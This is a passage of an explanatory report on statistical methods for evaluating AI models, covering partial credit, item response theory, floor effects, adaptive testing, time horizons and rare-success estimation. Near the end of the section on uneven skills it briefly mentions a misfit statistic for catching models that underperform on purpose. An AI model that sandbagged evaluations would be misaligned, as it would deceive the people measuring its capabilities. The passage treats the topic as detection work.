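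The group with language models had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that combined all five tasks. They estimated that access to language models would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests some benefit but does not establish one, because the interval runs from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling.

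Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many participants completed each. The group with language models was ahead on 21. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because a participant who completes a late step has usually completed the earlier ones. The analysis was also exploratory. Some of the early progress may have had little value, since participants with language models were quicker to submit their first requests for materials but no more likely to request the right ones.

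The trial therefore gives weak evidence that the models helped novices get further, and almost no evidence about whether they helped novices finish. Its result of 5.2% against 6.6% should not reassure anyone that language models make no difference, particularly since the models it tested are now more than a year old.

### Action efficiency in ARC-AGI-3

Even a score that gives partial credit can show little about partial success. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a benchmark of puzzle games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal. Each game has several levels of increasing difficulty. When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, but according to the paper, humans can solve 100% of the games.

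A low score does not mean that a model completed less than 1% of the levels. A completed level earns

(h/a)²,

where h is the number of actions that a typical first-time human player needed and a is the number the model took. If the human needed 10 actions and the model took 20, the model earns 25%. If it took 100, it would earn 1%. A level can earn at most 115%, and an unfinished level earns nothing. The game's score is a weighted average in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. A further cap prevents a model from making up for unfinished levels by playing the early ones very efficiently.

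The designers squared the ratio because they want to measure how efficiently a system learns, and squaring leaves little reward for blind trial and error. They gave the first level of each game the smallest weight because it is a tutorial that random play can occasionally solve.

As a result, very different performances can produce similarly low scores, and a model that completes two levels can score higher than one that completes 55. Suppose that each of the 55 games in the test set used for official scores has six levels, the minimum that the paper gives. A model that completes only the first level of every game, taking five times as many actions as the human player, scores about 0.19%. A model that completes only the first two levels of one game, taking as many actions as the human player, scores about 0.26%.

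The April revision of the paper lists launch scores of 0.50% for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.40% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 0.20% for GPT-5.4 and 0.10% for Grok-4.20. Each model therefore completed at least one level, but the scores do not show how many. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, a score of 0% means that a model completed no levels. This is true only before rounding. A published score of 0.00% could still include a completed level, since one slow first level would add about 0.003 percentage points. The order of such low scores also changes easily. In the figures that The Decoder reported at launch, Gemini was ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, and Grok had 0.00%.

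The comparison with humans mixes two measures. The human score of 100% means at least two people completed each game, not that the average player earned full marks. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports how many levels human players completed. In one game, only 2 of 14 players completed every level. The same count for the launch models would have shown directly how much of the benchmark they could do.

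Later results suggest that the early models probably completed only a few levels, rather than completing many slowly. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own tools for managing long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a "more binary-like pattern" in which leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game. If this was already true in March, the launch scores came from a handful of levels, but the scores alone are not enough to confirm this.

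### Objections to partial credit

Few real tasks are as uniform as the ten equal steps in the previous section, but adding up parts counts a point on an easy part the same as a point on a hard one. In MA-Bench, models met 58% of the requirements that a single document stated outright, 49% of those that combined several facts and 33% of those that required a judgement not found in any document. Two planners with the same total could therefore differ greatly in judgement.

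Weighting the parts by difficulty helps, but the choice of weights can change which model scores higher on the same results. Suppose one model always completes the first three levels of a five-level game, while another completes all five in 60% of its attempts and none in the rest. If every level counts equally, both score 60%. The second model scores 60% under any weights, but the first scores 40% if the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 5 for the last, and 80% if they fall from 5 to 1.

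Early steps may also be routine. A model may earn points for opening the right files or producing an answer in the right format without making any progress on the difficult part of the task. On the hardest task in ExpertCrowd-SWE, all seven models averaged between 2.3% and 2.7%. Because these scores are so close, the models probably earned them on the same minor criterion, so the scores are weak evidence that any of the models could begin the difficult part.

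Nearly finished work can be worthless. A software change that scores 0.60 might need ten more minutes of an engineer's time, or it might rest on a mistaken design that the engineer has to throw away. To measure its value to a person, someone would have to time people finishing the work with and without the model's attempt.

Finally, a rise in score from 30% to 40% need not represent the same gain in ability as a rise from 60% to 70%, since the designers could have written more criteria for one part of the task than for another. Partial credit makes small improvements visible, but it is risky to conclude from the shape of the score curve that progress is speeding up or slowing down.

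Most of these objections apply to combining the scores for the parts into one number. They are weaker when the scores are published separately, because readers can then see whether a model completed only the routine parts. The objection about nearly finished work remains, and some institutions address it by giving incomplete answers less than proportional credit.

### Vietnam's convex marking scheme

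Vietnam's national school-leaving exam includes questions with four true/false statements. Since 2025, the education ministry has marked these questions on a *convex* scale, where each additional correct answer earns more than the one before. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared this scheme with proportional marking.

| Correct statements | Official marks | Proportional marks |
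|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The fourth correct statement is worth as much as the first three together. Nguyen and colleagues interpret this as an institution's refusal to pay for knowledge that it cannot rely on. They tested eight models on official papers and calculated how many marks the scheme withheld per question. Six of the results were:

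| Model | Statements correct | Official marks per question | Marks withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 75.6% | 0.597 | 0.159 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.2% | 0.735 | 0.108 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 92.6% | 0.884 | 0.042 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.5% | 0.881 | 0.054 |
| GPT-5.5 | 96.7% | 0.948 | 0.020 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 0.949 | 0.024 |

Under the scheme, the weakest model lost about a fifth of its proportional marks and the strongest lost about a fortieth, which widened the gap between them from 0.22 to 0.35 marks per question. This is reasonable for someone who needs fully correct answers, but it hides early signs of ability, since a model that improves from no correct statements to two gains only a quarter of the marks.

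However, weak models would have earned some of the withheld marks by guessing. A model that flipped a coin for every statement would average 0.50 marks per question under proportional marking and 0.31 under the official scheme.

The marks lost depended on how a model's correct answers were distributed across questions, as well as on how many it had. Claude Sonnet 5 judged more statements correctly than Qwen3.5-27B but scored slightly lower, because the scheme gives more marks when correct answers are concentrated in the same questions. On the 2026 biology paper, Qwen3.5-27B judged 11 of 16 statements correctly (three, two, three and three across the four questions) and scored 1.75 marks. A fixed pattern of answers, chosen without reading the paper, also got 11 right (two, four, one and four) but scored 2.35. With so few questions, a lucky distribution of correct answers can affect the score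 more than knowledge does.

The marking scheme can also change how a model compares with people. On the 2025 history paper, Qwen3.5-27B ranked at the 77th percentile of 481,293 candidates under the official rules, but proportional marking would have put it at the 90th.

### When to report both scores

A tester should report both the completion rate and the partial score whenever completions are rare. If no model finishes the task, the completion rate cannot distinguish between models, and if only a few do, it is too imprecise to show small differences. Both scores are also useful when a person may finish the model's work, because the completion rate shows what the model can do alone and the scores on each part show where it needs help. For a job that nobody will check or repair, the completion rate should be the main result, and a high partial score should not make up for a low completion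 rate.

Reporting both an overall result and partial results usually takes little extra work once the grader has recorded the parts. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on a harness for interactive games, gives a success rate and a separate progress score on one of its benchmarks. *Tycho* (2026) reports levels completed and actions used alongside the ARC-AGI-3 score. Two versions of its agent each completed 162 levels, but one took 9,442 actions and the other 11,576. Separate counts let readers see whether a low score comes from unfinished levels or from using more actions.

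Testers who report partial scores should publish the parts and their weights, state what an empty or random attempt would earn, and check whether equal weights change the conclusion. They should fix the parts before they see the results, because once the results are in, it is easy to find a list of steps on which a favoured model does well. The parts also have to cover the range where attempts are likely to stop. Hong and colleagues registered a milestone for each laboratory task in advance, but most came so late that they could barely distinguish participants who had made substantial early progress from those who had made almost none.

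## Tests that are too hard for the system tested

When a test is far above a model's level, the model may fail every part of every task, and then partial credit doesn't help. The result is a *floor effect*, in which scores bunch at or near the minimum because the test is too hard to separate the systems taking it. Testers can add easier tasks, but they then have to decide how easy those tasks should be and how to compare a model that took easy tasks with one that took hard ones. Designers of exams for people handle both problems with *item response theory*, a family of statistical models that place test-takers' ability and tasks' difficulty on one scale.

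### Ability and difficulty on one scale

The two-parameter model describes each task by two numbers. The difficulty, b, is the ability at which a test-taker has an even chance of passing. The discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance of passing rises around that point. If θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, the chance of passing is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

With a discrimination of 1.5, a model passes 82% of the time if its ability is one unit above the task's difficulty and 18% of the time if it is one unit below. With a discrimination of 0.5, those figures are 62% and 38%, so the task separates the two models less well. The units are arbitrary, but testers often set zero at the average ability of an initial group of test-takers and make one unit equal to the standard deviation of that group's abilities.

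Testers estimate these numbers by giving the same tasks to many models and finding the values of a, b and θ that best explain which models passed which tasks. They can then hold a and b fixed and estimate a new model's ability from any selection of the tasks. Unlike pass rates, these estimates stay on the same scale when two models take different tasks.

How much a task reveals about a model's ability is its *information*:

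I(θ) = a²P(1 − P).

The product P(1 − P) is largest when P is 50% and close to zero when P is near 0% or 100%. A tester learns almost nothing from a result that was nearly certain in advance. The information from separate tasks adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information.

A task that every model fails gives no information about how those models differ. Its difficulty cannot be estimated either, because any sufficiently high value fits the data. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) started with 5,255 questions from eight safety benchmarks and removed 188 that had no valid answers or on which every model got the same result.

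### A 50-task test at the wrong difficulty

Suppose a test has 50 tasks, all with a discrimination of 1.5, and the model taking it has an ability of 0. The table shows what happens as the tasks get harder.

| Difficulty of the tasks | Chance of passing each task | Chance of scoring zero | Standard error of ability | Tasks needed for an error of 0.19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | almost none | 0.19 | 50 |
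| 1 | 18% | almost none | 0.24 | 84 |
| 2 | 4.7% | 9% | 0.44 | 277 |
| 3 | 1.1% | 58% | 0.90 | 1,150 |

At a difficulty of 3, the model will probably score zero, and the tester would need 23 times as many tasks to measure it as precisely as a well-matched test does. Even the standard error of 0.90 is too low, because the formula works badly when passes are rare. If the model fails all 50 tasks, the best-fitting ability is minus infinity, and the test gives only an upper limit on the model's ability. A model with an ability of 1.1 would score zero on this test about 6% of the time, so a zero does not firmly rule out an ability that high. That model would pass 84% of tasks with a difficulty of 0, while a model with an ability of −3, which would also score zero on the hard test, would pass 1% of them.

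Progress is also hard to see. If the next model has an ability of 1 instead of 0, the expected score on the hard test rises from about half a task to 2.4 tasks. On 50 tasks with a difficulty of 0.5, the same improvement would raise the expected score from 16 to 34.

A tester who does not know the model's ability in advance can use tasks with a range of difficulties. Ten tasks at each of −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3 give a standard error between 0.26 and 0.31 for any ability from −1 to 3. That error is somewhat larger than on a perfectly matched test but far smaller than on a badly matched one, and the test still works for the next model or two.

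### How test builders create floors

Benchmark builders often choose hard tasks because a test on which the best models already score 90% will soon be useless for comparing them. For example, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the company Scale AI assembled the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam with help from nearly 1,000 experts. The organisers rejected questions that leading models of the day could answer, as Phan, Gatti and colleagues explain in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question, about 13,000 questions stumped the models, and 2,500 survived review. The test therefore left out the questions that the models answered correctly, which would have shown much of what they knew.

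In early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 4.1% and o1 scored 8%, according to *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (Riemer and Peter, 2026). Scale AI warned at release, in *Humanity's Last Exam Text Only (Preview)*, that small differences in accuracy did not meaningfully separate the models. Some models answered a few of the questions correctly in the final round of testing, but a researcher at Scale AI said afterwards that this variation could be random.

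This kind of filter also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose experts propose 100 questions, and two equally able models can each answer 30 of them, including 15 that both can answer. If the builders filter with only the first model, they remove the 30 questions it can answer and keep the other 70. The first model then scores zero, while the second scores 15 out of 70, or 21%. In practice the first model would score slightly above zero, since its answers vary from one run to the next.

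Questions with wrong answer keys are especially likely to be kept, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong.

Scores later rose well above the floor. The top score was 38.3% in January 2026, according to Riemer and Peter, and Live Science reported 48.4% on 12 February. In September 2026, the exam's makers released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, and by November Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 80.2% on it. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, now lists the original exam as a legacy evaluation on its method page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, and uses HLE-Diamond in its current index. The 80.2% is not directly comparable with the earlier scores because the questions are different. None of these scores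 shows how much models improved before 2025, when nearly all of their progress was below the exam's floor.

In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE’s Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson fitted the two-parameter model to newer results. They gave the exam's 513 text-only multiple-choice questions to a range of models and kept the 29 models with nearly complete sets of answers. All 29 got the same 85 questions wrong. The other 428 questions had a median discrimination of 1.49, close to the value in the example above, and gave the most information at an ability of −0.35. Most of the models were near that level, and precision fell sharply above zero, where the strongest models were. Questions that had been too hard for the leading models of early 2025 measured mid-range models best a year or so later.

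These estimates are rough because only 29 models were used to fit two parameters for each of 428 questions, and the two-parameter model doesn't account for guessing. Average accuracy on those questions was 17%, which is what random guessing would average on questions with six options.

### Literacy tests for adults who can barely read

Adult literacy surveys had this problem long before AI benchmarks. A person who can read single words but not a newspaper article will fail almost every question on an ordinary reading test, and so will a person who can't recognise letters. A government that wants to plan basic classes needs to tell these two people apart.

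The 2003 National Assessment of Adult Literacy in the United States began with a few easy screening questions. People who did badly on these took a supplemental assessment instead of the main test. An interviewer showed them everyday printed material, such as product packaging, and asked questions aloud. The tasks started with identifying letters and words and moved on to short texts. This required separate materials and trained interviewers for a small share of the sample, but it spared those people a long test on which they would have failed nearly every task.

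The Survey of Adult Skills, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), added a test of *reading components* in its first round, in 2011–12. In three separate tasks, people matched a picture to one of four printed words, judged whether a sentence made sense, and chose the word that fitted as they read a short passage. People who failed the short opening section of the paper version took only these components.

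The OECD also described what adults at the bottom of its main literacy scale could do. The scale runs from 0 to 500, and scores under 176 are called "below Level 1". Adults with these scores can typically find one piece of information in a short text on a familiar topic, as long as the question uses the same words as the text.

AI testers could copy both ideas. They could use a short screening test to assign easier tasks to weak models, and report a description of the lowest band instead of a bare zero. Most of the work would be writing and checking the easier tasks, which no statistical method can produce from results on hard tasks alone.

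### Choosing tasks to suit the model

With a large enough stock of tasks, a tester can adjust the difficulty after every answer. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) adapted this technique from computerised exams in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*. They first used published results from 102 language models to estimate the difficulty of every question in six benchmarks and its discrimination, meaning how well it separates stronger models from weaker ones. To test a new model, their program picks the question expected to be most informative at its current estimate of the model's ability, grades the answer and updates the estimate, repeating this for a set number of questions. Weak models soon receive easy questions and strong models hard ones. The program also tends to avoid questions with low discrimination, many of which Hofmann and colleagues found had wrong answer keys.

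They tried the method on six models at many points during training, as the models went from near-random output to real competence. With ten questions per benchmark, they used each model's result to predict its rank on a second benchmark of the same ability. The predictions were off by 10.1 places on average, compared with 20.0 for an earlier method with the same number of questions. The results also fluctuated less from one point in training to the next (10.7 against 28.3 on their measure of variation). On MMLU, the collection of exam questions that Du and colleagues used in their study of emergence, the adaptive test gave more valid and more stable results than random selection did, while using one-fiftieth as many questions.

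The method's ability scores predicted performance elsewhere better than accuracy did, and its adaptive choice of questions made the results steadier.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had similar success with safety benchmarks, which test behaviour such as refusing harmful requests. On several of them, about ten adaptively chosen questions were enough to recover the full score, at 1% to 3% of the usual cost. The calibration can be fragile, however. When they fitted the statistical model to half of their test-takers and selected the 25 most discriminating questions from one benchmark, those questions kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination in the other half. Adding statistical assumptions that rule out extreme values raised this to 68%.

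Adaptive testing suits large collections of questions that are quick to run and that many models have already answered. It is much harder to apply to a new set of 50 software projects that each take hours to run and that only a handful of models have attempted. It also cannot select easy tasks if the collection has none. In early 2025, an adaptive version of Humanity's Last Exam would have had to select its easiest questions from 2,500 that models had already failed.

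### Using the probability of the right answer

Testers can also get more information from each hard question. When a model must answer a multiple-choice question immediately, its output includes a probability for every option. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, use the probability of the correct option as a *fractional response*, a score from 0 to 1. This distinguishes a model that gave the right answer a probability of 5% from one that gave it 40%, even if both chose the wrong option and would get the same pass/fail score.

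Takayama and Shimizu fit the same curve to fractional and pass/fail responses together, so models with only pass/fail records can still be placed on the scale. (Their formula multiplies the discrimination by 1.702, so a discrimination of 1.5 here corresponds to 0.88 in theirs.) The gain in precision from using probabilities depends on how closely they follow the curve. If their variance around it were a tenth of that of pass/fail results, the standard error on the hardest 50-task test above would fall from 0.90 to 0.29. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, adding models with probability responses improved the estimates of the questions' difficulty and discrimination more than adding models with pass/fail responses. Adding noisy pass/fail data to an already precise set of probabilities could make the estimates worse.

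The method has a narrow range of use. Many companies do not let outsiders see the probabilities. There is no simple probability for the final answer of a model that reasons at length first, or for a software project or a laboratory plan. The method also assumes that the average probability a model assigns to an answer equals its average success rate when it answers, which may not be true if the two come from different prompts. As with the Brier score in the dispute over emergent abilities, a tester has to correct for guessing before treating a higher probability as a sign of knowledge.

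### Levels with a fixed meaning

An ability score of 0.7 means little without knowing which models were used to calibrate the scale. A scale centred on the average model also shifts as stronger models are released. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) propose scales whose levels refer to people rather than to models.

Their framework has 18 scales for different kinds of ability and knowledge, each with levels from 0 to 5 and above. A language model reads each question and assigns it a level on every scale by following a written rubric. A question can thus demand a lot of mathematical reasoning and very little attention to detail. Romero and colleagues then tie the levels to the share of the world's population that would answer correctly. If that share is p, the difficulty is

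L = −log_B(p),

where B is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, level 0 covers questions that 10% to 100% of people could answer, level 1 covers 1% to 10%, and level 2 covers 0.1% to 1%. A question that 3% of people could answer is at level 1. With a base of 5 it would be at level 2, so the choice of base matters, and Romero and colleagues estimate it separately for each scale.

On scales like these, a model that fails every level 4 question can still receive a result, such as level 2 in reasoning and level 3 in knowledge. A tester can also tell from the question levels alone whether a benchmark has any questions easy enough for a weak model.

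The estimate of p is the weak point, because nobody has given these questions to a representative sample of the world's population. Romero and colleagues start from the results of real groups, such as pupils in international school tests, and ask a language model to adjust for age, schooling, language and other differences. They checked the method by predicting a full sample's results from those of a subgroup, and the best versions had small errors. This is useful evidence, but the people in those samples resemble each other far more than they resemble everyone else. The levels are probably more reliable for ranking the questions than for estimating what share of humanity a model outperforms.

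### Time horizons

METR's *time horizon* uses the length of a task as its measure of difficulty. It is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, from a few seconds to many hours, and runs the model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve for the chance of success against task length:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−s · log₂(h/t))).

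Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the AI model's 50% horizon, and s is how steeply success falls each time the task length doubles. The formula has the same form as the two-parameter model, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty, but the slope belongs to the AI model instead of the task. It also differs in taking the difficulties from human times, so a task that every AI model fails still has a place on the scale.

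The tester can read the curve at any success rate, and METR's estimates show how much the choice matters. METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, and had also measured OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the same suite of tasks.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes | 32 minutes |

Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was almost eleven times as long as its 80% horizon. Claude's horizon was much longer than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's at 50% and slightly shorter at 80%, because Claude's success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer. The order is uncertain, since the confidence interval for Claude's 50% horizon ran from under two hours to more than twenty. METR has since changed its task suite, so these figures are not directly comparable with its later ones.

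The 80% horizon is the better guide for someone who wants to delegate work without checking it closely, but it can greatly understate what a model can do. Claude Opus 4.5 has an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, yet its 50% and 80% horizons together imply a success rate of about 43% on eight-hour tasks. The 50% horizon is therefore more useful for early warning. It is also easier to estimate, because tasks with a near-even chance of success provide the most information. A 20% horizon would detect even weaker ability. The curve for Claude Opus 4.5 puts it at about 50 hours, but this is an extrapolation, since nearly all of METR's tasks were shorter than that.

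Publishing the slope, or both horizons, lets readers calculate the success rate at any task length. The rate also depends on the budget for each task, so a horizon applies only to the budget used to measure it.

The usual horizon still has a pass mark on every task. In a July 2026 note, METR compares this *binary* horizon with a *continuous* one. For the binary horizon, the tester chooses a reference score on each task, finds how long a person needs to reach it, and records only whether the model reached it too. For the continuous one, the tester keeps the model's actual score and finds how long a person would need to match it.

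Suppose the task is to speed up a program, and skilled people typically make it 1.2 times as fast after two hours, 1.5 times after eight hours and 1.8 times after forty. If the reference score is 1.5, a model that reaches 1.45 and a model that reaches 1.2 both fail the eight-hour task. On the continuous measure, the first model matches about seven hours of a skilled person's work and the second matches two.

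METR describes the continuous method as much more statistically efficient. It takes more work to set up, because the tester needs to know how people's scores rise over time, while the binary method needs only one point on that curve. It adds nothing if the task can only be passed or failed. It also stops working once a model scores higher than people can in any amount of time, because no human time then matches its score.

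### Models with uneven skills

All of these methods put a model at one point on a scale. The two-parameter model assumes that a model with higher ability has a higher chance of success on every task. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, show how this assumption can fail. OpenBuddy and Smaug, two versions of the same 70-billion-parameter model, differed by only seven correct answers on 5,761 reasoning questions. But no single ability score can describe how they differed, because OpenBuddy was better at questions about the order of adjectives and Smaug was better at logical deduction.

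Some of the unevenness has little to do with skill and comes from habits such as favoring one answer letter. Luo and colleagues also compared two versions of a smaller model on 250 questions about humorous changes to names. The versions scored 109 and 113, but one did about 30 percentage points better when the correct option was A, and the other did about 35 points better when it was C. In a ranking of 1,348 models, correcting the scores for such habits could move a model hundreds of places.

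Models also struggle with some tasks that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 simple prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Models that can do advanced mathematics still fail some of these, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. This is a problem for any scale that bases task difficulty on human performance, including the time horizon. The problem may be smaller than the examples suggest, because the top five models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly in a single attempt, even though Kelly and colleagues chose prompts partly because a failure would be surprising.

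The number of scales a test needs depends on what it covers. In the eight safety benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied, one factor explained 47% of the differences between models and three explained 77%. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly at answering harmless requests that looked harmful, so one overall score would have combined opposite tendencies. But Hofmann and colleagues got their best results with one scale for each benchmark, and worse results with either several scales within a benchmark or one scale for all six.

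Sharma and colleagues conclude that Humanity's Last Exam measures a single general ability, despite its eight subject areas. Their main evidence is a statistic of 0.998 out of 1 for how much of the variation a general factor explains. But they calculated it from a model that assumed one factor, and with 428 questions the formula gives 0.97 even if every question has a discrimination of only 0.3. Abilities estimated within four large subject areas correlated with overall ability at 0.81 to 0.87, which is better evidence. It supports a strong common factor but leaves room for differences between subjects, especially since each subject's questions also count towards the total.

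Adaptive testing can underestimate a model with uneven skills. If the model fails a few easy questions because they involve pictures, the program lowers its ability estimate and selects easier questions, so it may never reach the hard mathematical ones that the model could answer. A tester can reduce this risk by keeping a separate scale for each skill and by giving every model a few hard tasks regardless of its earlier answers. To look for models that underperform on purpose, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use a statistic that flags models whose answers fit the curve badly, such as those that pass hard questions and fail easy ones. Testers could also use this statistic to identify models for which a single ability score is the wrong summary.

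## Rare successes and the number of attempts

Even a test with tasks of suitable difficulty can miss an ability that a model shows only occasionally. If a model succeeds 2% of the time, there is about an 82% chance (0.98^10) that it will fail all of ten independent attempts and score zero, the same as a model that never succeeds. More attempts can distinguish the two models, but the number needed grows quickly as successes become rarer.

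### What a score of zero rules out

If the success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. A higher success rate makes such a run less likely. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which the chance of n failures falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate compatible with the result | Chance of this result if the true rate is 2% |
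|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 98% |
| 10 | 26% | 82% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 55% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 13% |
| 149 | 2.0% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | almost none |

The 26% in the second row is an upper bound, not an estimate of the model's ability. A model with a higher success rate would fail all ten attempts less than one time in 20. For more than about 30 attempts, 3/n is a good approximation to the bound, where n is the number of attempts.

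The same arithmetic applies when every attempt succeeds. In late 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network in all 12 attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Astra's result is compatible with a success rate as low as 78%. If Sol also had 12 attempts, its result is compatible with a rate as high as 22%.

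Long tasks make extra attempts expensive. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on this network took about 15 hours and cost $168. If a model succeeds on 2% of attempts, an evaluator needs 149 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, which would cost about $25,000 at that price.

### Attempts that are not independent

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Repeated attempts at the same few tasks usually violate this. Suppose a model always solves 2% of the tasks in some field and never solves the rest. A tester picks ten tasks at random and runs each 100 times. There is an 82% chance that the model can't solve any of the ten, and repeating them doesn't change that chance. All 1,000 attempts would then fail, and the formula would give an upper bound of 0.3%. The correct upper bound on the share of tasks the model can solve is 26%, the bound for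 ten attempts.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, discusses a milder form of the problem in red-team tests, where testers try to make a model produce harmful output. Test builders often write many prompts from one template, so the results within each group resemble each other. Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the *design effect*,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

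where m is the number of attempts per group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With 100 attempts in groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the attempts carry about as much information as 53 independent ones. This is only an approximation, and Kaur advises testers to fit a statistical model of the correlation instead of putting 53 into the formula for the bound.

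Testers also have to say what counts as one attempt. Anthropic's report on Claude 2 described a test with 328 prompts and five responses to each. Four prompts produced a response that the graders judged too harmful. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that produce such a response. But a user receives one response at a time, and readers can't calculate the rate per response because the report does not give the number of harmful responses. A human expert who sends 100 messages, each adapted to the last reply, has run a single trial. To run a second, the tester has to start again with a different expert or a fresh random seed.

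### PassUntil

A tester who wants an estimate of a low success rate, and not only an upper bound, can keep sampling until the model succeeds. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, called this method PassUntil. They developed it during the dispute over emergent abilities, when Schaeffer and colleagues had shown that extra test questions could reveal weak ability in small models. Hu and colleagues made extra attempts at each question instead. Their procedure for one question has four steps:

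1. Sample an answer from the model and grade it immediately.
2. Continue until r answers have passed, where r is usually 1 or 2.
3. Record the total number of attempts, K, and estimate the success rate as r/K.
4. If the passes do not come, stop at a cap. This was 10,000 attempts for programming problems and 100,000 for the other tasks.

If the second pass comes on attempt 400, for example, the estimate is 0.5%. Sampling stops after a few attempts on easy questions, so most of the compute goes to the hard ones.

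Stopping after only a few passes biases the estimated success rate upward, because an early lucky pass produces a very high estimate and no unlucky run can produce one equally far below the truth. With a true success rate of 1%, the estimates average about 4.7% if testing stops at the first pass and 1.9% if it stops at the second. A tester who waits for at least two passes can remove this bias by using (r − 1)/(K − 1) as the estimate, where r is the number of passes and K is the number of attempts.

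Hu and colleagues then fitted a trend across model sizes. They assumed that the success rate P depends on the number of parameters N as

P = exp(−cN^(−α)),

with c and α positive. This has the same form as the curve Schaeffer and colleagues used for single tokens. Taking logarithms twice turns it into a straight line:

log(−log P) = log c − α log N.

A success rate of one in 10,000 gives a usable point on a trend line, although an ordinary test would record it as zero. On one programming problem, models with 0.5, 0.9 and 1.5 billion parameters succeeded on 0.06%, 0.19% and 0.81% of attempts. If each model had made only ten attempts, there would have been about a 90% chance that all three scored zero, leaving no visible trend.

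The researchers trained two series of models, one on code and one on a mix of code and other text. In each series, they used the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the success rate of a model with 2.4 billion. They fitted a separate curve to each question and averaged the predictions. For questions that the small models almost never passed, they also used the loss on a correct answer.

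| Test and training text | Predicted success rate | Actual success rate | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, code | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
| Programming, mixture | 4.402% | 4.279% | 2.9% |
| Questions about dates, mixture | 0.352% | 0.346% | 1.7% |
| Films described in emojis, mixture | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

The paper's abstract gives only the first error, the smallest of the four. All four predictions were still useful, since most testers would have treated success rates below 1% as zero. But the work is now mainly of historical interest, because the target model was small even for 2023 and only 1.6 times the size of the largest model used for the predictions.

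The straight line did not fit every task. On five of eight tasks that required models to copy unusual patterns, success rates rose faster with model size than the formula allows, so a forecast from small models would have been too low. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models had no passes in 100,000 attempts. That result only puts an upper limit of about 0.003% on their success rate, so it provides no data point for fitting the line.

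### Why guessable answers spoil the method

PassUntil needs tasks that a model without the ability would almost never pass. A model that guesses at random on four-option questions passes 25% of the time, so sampling until it succeeds measures its luck. If a second model knows the answer in 1% of attempts and guesses in the rest, its success rate is 25.75%. A tester would need about 14,000 attempts to be reasonably sure that this was better than guessing. If the answer could not be guessed, 299 attempts would give the second model a 95% chance of at least one success.

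Free-text answers can be guessable too. In the film test, an answer passed if the film's title appeared anywhere in it, and some titles were common words such as "it". Small and large models passed these questions at similar rates, because both produced common words by chance. Hu and colleagues removed nine of the 50 films for this reason. They also removed three of the 50 date questions because a model could answer those three by copying a date from the question.

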